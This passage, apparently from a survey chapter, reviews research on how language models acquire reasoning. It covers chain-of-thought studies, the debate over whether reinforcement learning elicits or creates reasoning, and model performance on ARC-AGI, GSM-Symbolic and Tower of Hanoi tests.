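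Shinnick and colleagues also replaced the stack in their data with a queue, which returns the oldest item first, and left the sequences of operations the same. In the earlier example, the queue would contain B and C instead of A and C. A few lines of code can simulate either memory, and networks trained on either later predicted text about equally well. But on the questions that require several facts, the networks trained on queues did worse than those with no first stage. This result may be the hardest to explain with a single measure of useful difficulty.

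## How much reasoning a model has before reinforcement learning

The language models that do best on mathematics get further training after they learn to predict text, usually reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Their scores after this training therefore don't show how much of their reasoning came from predicting text. To find that out, researchers study base models, which have completed prediction training but not instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

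Models often do better on hard problems when they write a chain of thought before answering. The intermediate steps add no information about the problem, so it isn't obvious why they help, or how a model could have learned to use them by predicting text.

### Why writing out steps helps

One explanation is that most texts discuss only a few closely related things. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but is unlikely to mention the city's climate, which is described on the page on Paris. A model that first writes that the capital of France is Paris can rely on two common connections instead of one rare one.

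The same reasoning applies to any quantities A, B and C if A affects C only through B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B

Suppose each quantity is 0 or 1, with both values equally common. B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. If A is 1, then C is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never been trained on A and C together will probably output 0.5, the overall frequency of C = 1. If it generates a value for B first, it will output 0.9 or 0.1 depending on that value, and its outputs will average 0.82 over many attempts.

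Prystawski and colleagues tested this on artificial worlds of 100 variables, each 0 or 1, in which some variables influenced others. Each training text listed the values of a few variables that were close together in the network of influences. In each world, the researchers chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never put both members of a pair in the same text. They trained a small transformer on a million of these texts, then had it predict one member of a pair from the other.

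When the model answered directly, its estimates for these pairs soon stopped improving. After about 120 million tokens of training, its estimates came very close to the true probabilities if it could first choose other variables and write out their values. Each estimate was an average of ten attempts, because a single series of steps gave noisy results.

Writing out irrelevant variables did not help. The steps also made little difference when each training text listed almost all the variables. When the texts grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model learned few reliable relations to chain together, and its answers stayed close to each variable's overall frequency. Training on small groups of related variables was also more efficient than training on complete lists, which included both members of every pair. A model trained on complete lists needed more than three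 times as much training to predict the pairs equally well without steps.

None of the training texts contained an inference from one variable to a distant one. The model learned local relations by predicting text, and chaining them gave good answers to questions that no text had covered. But the format of the texts helped, because each one named its last variable as the "target" at the start and then listed other variables until it reached the target. This trained the model to write related facts on the way to a stated goal. Ordinary prose is less orderly, which makes useful steps harder to choose.

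### The order in which mathematical skills appear

Chaining steps is useful only if the model can carry out each step. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) studied when a language model acquires such skills. They took 44 kindergarten to eighth-grade skills from the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum that most US states use. For each skill, a program generated new symbolic problems and GPT-4 turned them into words. GPT-4 then translated the word problems back into symbols, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answer had changed.

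They gave these problems to saved versions of Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, from different stages of its training. The skills appeared in an order that correlated with the school curriculum, although the training text came in random order. This fits the idea that gradient descent reaches harder procedures through easier ones that already improve prediction. However, simple sums may also be more common in text, and problems for older children usually take more steps, which allows more mistakes. The finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested did not follow the school order exactly either, averaging 59% on fifth-grade skills, 78% on sixth-grade and 38% on eighth-grade.

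### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. The program compares mathematical answers with the known answer and runs tests on code. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Training then changes the weights to make rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, and the reward does not depend on whether the steps are sound.

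In reinforcement learning, the model can learn only from responses it produces. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, compares responses to the same problem, so the model learns nothing about correctness if they are all wrong. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will contain a correct one.

Researchers disagree about what this training adds. Some think it creates new reasoning. Others think it mainly elicits reasoning that the base model already has, by making rare successes common. Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

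pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of being right at least once in 256 attempts.

Allowing many attempts can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

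### Evidence that base models can already solve the problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this reversal in real models. It compares base models of 7 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with versions trained with reinforcement learning. On six mathematics tests, the trained versions did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the six tests, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

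The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' responses, which suggests that the base models could have produced those responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models sample good solutions more efficiently but does not give them fundamentally new ways to reason. They left open whether longer training or better exploration could do more.

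If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely responses more likely, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without further training. They raised the probability of each complete response to a power, which increases the share of responses that were already likely. Suppose a model chooses method A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. It chooses method B 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each has a probability of 30%. Raising these three probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives method A a 61% share. Favouring the likelier choice at the first step would have increased method B's share instead.

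Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible response, so the procedure repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point onward and uses the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep. Karan and Du report that the procedure nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and beat it on the programming test HumanEval.

These results did not carry over fully to other models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to three base models on the MATH500 problems. It raised their accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, but reinforcement learning added about 10 more. On the AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition for school students, the two models they tested did not improve consistently. With the procedure, 22% of the smaller model's responses contained no final answer, compared with 12% with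 ordinary sampling. They limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and a higher limit might have helped. Still, reinforcement learning evidently does more than make likely responses likelier.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, picked out 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 responses per problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. This is only limited support for elicitation, because the problems were not very hard for the original model. It solved them 23.5% of the time on a single sampled attempt, and solved 78% of them within eight attempts. We can infer little from this result about problems that a base model almost never solves.

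### Lucky guesses and badly formatted answers

A high pass@k does not always reflect reasoning, because a faulty argument can end in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. A model that can rule out most of the numbers would guess correctly more often, without solving the problem.

To check whether the models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read responses by hand. They took school word problems that a model solved in some, but less than 5%, of its attempts, and checked the steps in every response with the right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For similarly hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one unclear case for the base model. Base models also overtook trained ones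 on programming tests, which are hard to pass by luck, although those base models had already been instruction-tuned. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the base models' successes, but the sample of very difficult problems was small.

Single-attempt scores can instead understate a base model's reasoning, because the model may work out the right answer but present it in the wrong format. In a second small model, Du and colleagues found that a short period of reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when correct answers also had to be in the required format. The share of responses in that format rose from 9% to 53%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the apparent gain came from better formatting.

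They then continued the training for another 2,000 steps, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain. Short training runs may therefore make reinforcement learning look more superficial than it is.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from problems that models could not solve at first. The researchers invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each item is a move forwards or backwards. Adding "FWD (ad)" to "BACK (ef)" combines 3 steps forwards with 33 steps back, so the answer is 30 steps back, or "BACK (ec)". The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

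A problem counted as unsolved if a model had failed all 128 attempts before training. After training, models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The training problems contained no combinations of operations, so reinforcement learning could not have picked out successful multi-step solutions and made them more common.

Wang and colleagues explain the gain by the way the probabilities of getting each step right multiply, so that a moderate improvement per step makes a complete solution much more likely. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability is 0.7⁵, or 17%, which is about 70 times as high.

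The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the ability was absent. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing all 128, but it would probably succeed at least once in a thousand. The starting models may therefore have been able to solve some of the "unsolved" problems, but too rarely for it to show in 128 attempts. Nearly all of these models had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what they had learned from prediction alone. Even so, a model that solves a problem 60% of the time is far more useful than one that might solve it once in several hundred attempts, whether or not the ability counts as new.

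The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training for the highest average reward.

Prediction alone can also leave a model unable to use what it has learned. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues demonstrated this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2026), using the task of multiplying 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. In the training data, 25% of the examples included the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the final product. The long examples are easy to learn because each step requires a single multiplication. The short ones are extremely hard because a method that ignores even one of the 50 numbers does no better than chance, so, as on the star graph, a partly correct method doesn't lower the loss.

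Small transformers learned the long method and used it in 25% of their sampled responses, the same share as in the training data. They guessed in the rest, so their accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%. But when they always chose the most likely token, they gave short answers and were right only half the time, even after training on more than ten million examples.

The reason lies in how the responses begin. A long response starts with the first input number, and a short response has an even chance of starting with the same number. Once the model has written that number, the probability that the response is a long one is

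0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The model is therefore more likely to end the response than to continue it. Long examples would have to make up more than a third of the data to change this.

Reinforcement learning solves the problem quickly. Long responses are nearly always right and short ones are right half the time, so although 25% of all responses are long, 40% of the rewarded ones are. Training on the rewarded responses raises the share of long ones towards 40%, which is above a third, and further rounds raise it more. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% after a few rounds.

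Tsilivis and colleagues call this a separation between prediction and prediction followed by reinforcement learning. The separation is real, but it is better evidence that reinforcement learning elicits reasoning than that it creates it. The models had already learned the step-by-step method by predicting demonstrations in the data. They had not learned to prefer it, because the loss rewards a model for matching the mixture of good and bad responses in its training text. The task also illustrates the weakness of pass@k, since a model that only guessed would be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time.

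### A few hundred decisions

Zhang and colleagues looked for the places in a response where reinforcement learning makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and tested the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems. They then generated responses with the base model, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

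| Who writes the response | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own likeliest token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement. The word "Alright", which the trained model usually starts with, recovered about a third by itself. The other choices were harder to reproduce, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which often introduce a correction, did not have the same effect.

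These results suggest that the base model can carry out most of the steps but makes poorer decisions about what to do next. However, the combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% means that the trained model chose roughly 250 tokens in each. It also had to process the whole response to choose them, and some of those tokens may have contained the reasoning that the base model lacked.

The combination also preserved much of the base model's variety. It solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve a model's decisions while narrowing the range of solutions it tries. This would explain why trained models can solve more problems than their base models when given one attempt but fewer when given hundreds.

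### When there is something to elicit

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it can carry out each step but almost never produces a complete solution, the difficulty is combining the steps. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs more training data before reinforcement learning can help.

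Differences in how much reasoning models have before reinforcement learning account for much of the conflicting evidence. Most of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested already produced some complete solutions, so reinforcement learning had a lot to elicit. Wang and colleagues' models often failed because individual steps were unreliable, and training on single steps could correct that. Qu also cites an experiment in which models had learned functions f and g only separately, then learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning.

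A model that has mastered the individual steps of a task may still not improve with reinforcement learning. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some carried out every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. After training on a modest number of examples that combined the steps, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. Training on easier or intermediate cases enabled the improvement, as it did in the experiments on star graphs.

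### What base models learn from

The elicitation results show that a model could reason before reinforcement learning, but not that it learned to do so from ordinary web text. The ability could also come from mid-training, a stage many developers add in which the model still predicts the next token, but on a selected mixture of text that often includes worked problems.

The developers of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, released saved versions from throughout its training, which allowed Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, to study two stages of that training separately. The first stage used a broad collection of text, mostly from the web, and the second used a selected mixture of high-quality and task-focused data. Mao, Yu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to versions from both stages and tested them on newly generated arithmetic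 problems.

A version's accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor predictor of how much it could learn. Two versions that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Early in the first stage, even rewards for correct answers hardly helped, but they became effective later in that stage, so predicting mostly web text had evidently taught the model something that reinforcement learning could use. In mid-training, the model could also make large gains with random rewards.

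Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any lasting improvement must draw on what the model already knows and on the prompt. Mao and colleagues compared a version of a model from the end of the first training stage with one from early mid-training. They trained both on the same responses and random rewards, to check whether the later version improved more only because it produced better responses to learn from. When the responses came from the earlier version, that version reached at most 9.5%, while the later one reached 80.0%. The later version had only 5 billion tokens of additional training, after about 3.9 trillion in the first stage.

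The average gains were much smaller, at 0.6 percentage points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. The 80.0% was the best of 16 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, even if the training doesn't. The experiment is good evidence that the two versions respond differently to the same training, but does not show that random rewards reliably improve a model.

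Another experiment suggests that some of the improvement comes from eliciting a way of working that the model had already learned. Mao and colleagues trained a mid-training version with random rewards. The prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, followed by meaningless tokens instead of a problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. It never rose above 23% when the prompts contained only random tokens, without the instruction.

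The effect of "Alright" on Qwen3-4B-Base may have a similar origin. Zhang and colleagues cite research that traces such openings to the models' training data and gives "Alright" as the example for Qwen3. If so, the base model had already learned to write reasoning in that style, and the word made it more likely to do so.

Such text can add abilities that reinforcement learning does not. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses, extended the range of problems the model could solve, even when it had many attempts. Distillation usually relies on next-token prediction, so a base model whose training text includes another model's worked solutions has in effect been partly distilled. It still learned to reason by predicting text, but some of that text came from a model that had already undergone its own training.

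## Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

Much of the evidence about base models comes from mathematics problems, which are common on the web. A model can do well on them partly by recognising types of problem that appeared in its training text. To reduce this advantage, some researchers write puzzles that should be unlike anything in that text and test finished language models on them, regardless of how those models were trained.

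### Letter strings in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies, the kind of puzzle Yang and colleagues gave Llama, as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if abcd changes to abce, the expected answer for ijkl is ijkm.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string problems and other analogy tests to GPT-3 and people. GPT-3 matched or beat the average human score on most types of problem. Some problems required removing a repeated letter, and others required applying a rule about letters to numbers. Human scores varied a great deal, and Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that Webb and colleagues relied on their own intuitions to decide which answers were correct.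 For example, if abcd changes to abce, the expected answer for ijkl is ijkm, but someone who answers ijke because the last letter became e has also found a rule.

Familiarity is a more serious problem, because the alphabet often appears in order in web text and a model could continue "ijkl" with "m" by repeating a memorized sequence. The first critique, *Response* (2023), reported that GPT-3 failed simple variants that used a made-up alphabet, while people did well.

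Lewis and Mitchell tested people and three GPT models on alphabets in which some letters had changed places. Suppose m and r are exchanged, so that part of the alphabet runs

… j k l r n o p q m s …

The example is still abcd → abce, since none of its letters has moved. But r now follows l, so ijkl becomes ijkr. A model that applies the relation "next in the alphabet" to the alphabet in the prompt will get this right, while one that relies on the usual order will answer ijkm. People's accuracy stayed high on such variants, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on the more complex problems, where people and models both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

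Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a scrambled alphabet requires the solver to count along a list to find each letter's position, and that language models count badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed at roughly human level.

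This is good evidence that GPT-4 could identify the relation in an unfamiliar alphabet. It is less convincing as an explanation for every failure, because the ijkl item requires no counting. The solver only has to find l in the list and read the next letter, which even an induction head could do. The people in the experiments also managed without code. GPT-4 therefore seems to have understood the rule abstractly but lacked a general procedure for applying it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether understanding the rule or having such a procedure counts as reasoning.

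The result also says little about prediction, because the main GPT-3 version in the original study had received further training to follow instructions.

### Chollet's case for ARC

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave a more general reason for testing models on unfamiliar problems in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can get a system to reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. Skill at chess therefore doesn't show how easily the system would learn a different game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

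He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the other after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle. The puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

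One common sort of rule moves objects as if gravity were pulling them. Here is a miniature version, with numbers for colours, 0 for an empty cell, and slashes between rows:

- 2 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 3
- 4 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 / 5 0 0

The first pair is consistent with a rule that moves every coloured cell to the bottom row. The second pair shows that a falling cell stops when it lands on another, so 0 7 0 / 0 6 0 / 0 0 0 should become 0 0 0 / 0 7 0 / 0 6 0. Memorised answers don't help, and two examples are too few for ordinary training, so the solver needs a way to propose and check rules.

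Models trained mainly by prediction did very badly. In a December 2024 post for ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, Chollet wrote that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, only 5% in 2024. Then an early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, scored 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet as calling this "a genuine breakthrough".

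ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "base LLMs" for models that answer without extended reasoning. Many of these have had instruction tuning, so they are not true base models. Their low scores show what they could do when they had to answer at once, and they might have done better with a better way of using what they had learned.

### From 3% to 95%

ARC Prize replaced the first set of puzzles with harder ones in 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, as of May that year, o3 at its medium setting scored 53.0% on the old puzzles and 3.0% on the new. Scores below 5% may reflect accidental matches, so 3.0% was hardly distinguishable from failure. In another 2025 comparison by ARC Prize, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without extended reasoning, scored 0.0%, while Claude Opus 4, which could think for up to 16,000 tokens, scored 8.6%.

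In March 2026, ARC Prize released a third version made up of small games. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take on a first attempt. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) justifies this measure by arguing that each action is a piece of experience and that an intelligent system should need few of them. The best model at release scored 0.50%.

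The following scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, in per cent:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

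The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from below 10% to over 95% in about a year and a half. A similar rise on ARC-AGI-3 took about six months.

The last column appears to mix scores from two kinds of test, which differ in their harness, the software that passes a game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score of Astra, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 model, as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so the 99.95% in the table evidently came from the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that GPT-5.6's 7.78% came from the Standard harness. On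 that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra.

Even that is a very large improvement. Astra took notes on the games in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what order actions had to follow. One note was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline was the median among people who completed the level, from a pool of roughly 500 members of the public, so people who gave up did not weaken it. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they solved.

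Writing rules as symbols and then using them to choose actions comes close to abstract reasoning, as the term is used in this subject. In the Standard harness, the notes were the main thing Astra carried from one step to the next. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that they were incidental to how it chose its moves, as Claude's account of its addition was to how it added. The games are still narrow, with fixed rules, no chance and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

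### What caused the rise

Developers made at least six changes between GPT-3 and GPT-6. They trained larger models on more text, added reinforcement learning, let models write longer chains of thought, added search over candidate answers, trained on similar puzzles and improved the software around the model. Most published comparisons are between models that differ in several of these ways at once.

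ARC Prize's tests of Astra separate two of them, because the weights are the same in every run and only the harness and the reasoning effort vary:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort, but it also scored higher with reasoning effort set to none than at low effort, which is hard to explain. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. This may be because a model with a full record of its earlier moves does not need to work out the rules again every turn. Astra even scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum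 effort. But Astra had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so its score with no reasoning effort does not show what training on prediction alone would have achieved.

Software had helped the previous model too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing its conversations roughly tripled its score. Three times 7.8% is only about 23%, far below what Astra reached with similar help. Some of the remaining difference must come from Astra's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but OpenAI does not say how much each contributed.

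Very small networks can solve many ARC puzzles without learning from ordinary text. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights and repeatedly revises its own answer, reached about 45%, according to ARC Prize. CompressARC solved 20–34% without any pretraining. It trains a new network on each puzzle and looks for a short description of the examples, much as Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives more weight to short programs.

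A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore not by itself evidence that predicting text led to reasoning. Such training can also be specific to one benchmark, since scores fell on ARC-AGI-2 to about 17% for Cognizant's network, 8% for the Tiny Recursive Model and 4% for CompressARC.

Large models have probably also trained on similar puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the early o3 had trained on 75% of the public training set, which ARC's rules allow. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives less direct evidence for Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning matched numbers to colours by ARC's usual code although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Keeping the test puzzles hidden stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar puzzles. Repeated testing can also leak information. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that competitors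 made about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and that ARC's designers suspected the first version was overfit as a result.

The table of scores gives a rough indication of how well such practice transfers. Inkling 2 Small solves 96.5% of the first set and 81.7% of the second but scores 2.55% on the games. GPT-5.6 shows a similar drop. If these models had learned a fully general way of finding rules from grids, they should have been able to apply at least some of it to the games. However, the games also test exploration and long memory, and the harness clearly lowered GPT-5.6's score, so the drop is not a clean measure of transfer.

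Search could solve a good part of ARC-AGI-1 before language models could. In 2020, a program called Icecuber, which tried combinations of hand-written operations on the grids, scored 17.0%. Together, that year's entries solved 49% of the puzzles, counting every puzzle that at least one entry solved. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* argues that o3 also succeeded by testing huge numbers of combinations, which works only where a solver can check candidates in advance. In 2025, ARC Prize identified the main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a program, tests it on the examples and revises it. These loops often use a language model to propose the programs, so their scores reflect both the model's ability and the search.

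Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system acquires a skill, so cost matters as well as accuracy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand. A system that tries a thousand rules to reach the same accuracy has acquired the skill less efficiently than one that tries three. Astra took few actions, which is evidence against brute force within the games, but it could still have considered many plans before each action.

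So the Astra comparisons isolate only two causes, the harness and the length of reasoning, and the small networks show only that fairly high scores on the first set are possible without text. The ARC scores do not compare a large model before and after reinforcement learning on the same unfamiliar puzzles with the same software, though researchers have made such comparisons on mathematics, as in the dispute over elicitation. The ARC scores establish that trained networks can infer new rules and act on them, but how much of that ability came from prediction is still an open question.

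### Familiar problems with something changed

Another way to look for shortcuts is to alter problems that models usually solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned school word problems from a popular test into templates to change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, particularly when the numbers changed, and the same model's score varied from one set of versions to another.

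Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

Subtracting the five looks like a shortcut in the strict sense. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so using every number usually works, but it fails on these problems. A person who assumes the remark must matter could make the same mistake, though, and the experiment had no human comparison group. The smaller losses from changed names and numbers are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because harder arithmetic can also cause them.

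Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on puzzles that got harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs. Their chains of thought also got shorter as the puzzles approached that size, although the models had not reached their token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help much.

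The critics mainly replied that the tests often measured something other than reasoning. Alex Lawsen made two such objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but both objections are easy to check.

One objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write out in full. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs require 32,767. At ten tokens per move, listing them would take about 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The other objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models were marked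 wrong for not finding a solution.

Neither objection explains all the failures. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but models failed on it too. They also failed on a solvable river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, even though they could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard example in programming courses, while the river puzzle with more than two pairs is rarer, so familiarity may account for part of the difference.

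Small mistakes also add up, as they do when carrying digits in long sums. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without an error, so accuracy can collapse sharply even when a model has a procedure but follows it slightly unreliably. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that solved 15 discs. Writing a program avoids having to list every move, but such programs appear in many textbooks, so this result is poor evidence that models can reason about unfamiliar problems.

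### Easy questions in 2026

The models that failed these tests are now one or two years old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models for the same weakness in a different way. Its 544 simple questions about text and images come in groups of four closely related versions. For example, models must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

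The best five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on all four members of a group, and the weakest of all 18 models did so for fewer than one group in five. The top models succeeded at least once in every group.

Most of the fall from about 97% to 85.8% follows from arithmetic, so it is not strong evidence that the models rely on a brittle shortcut. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four questions in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. The best models' mistakes therefore seem to be spread over many groups of questions rather than concentrated in a few that they nearly always get wrong. This fits a general procedure that sometimes fails, though many narrow gaps in the models' abilities could produce the same pattern.

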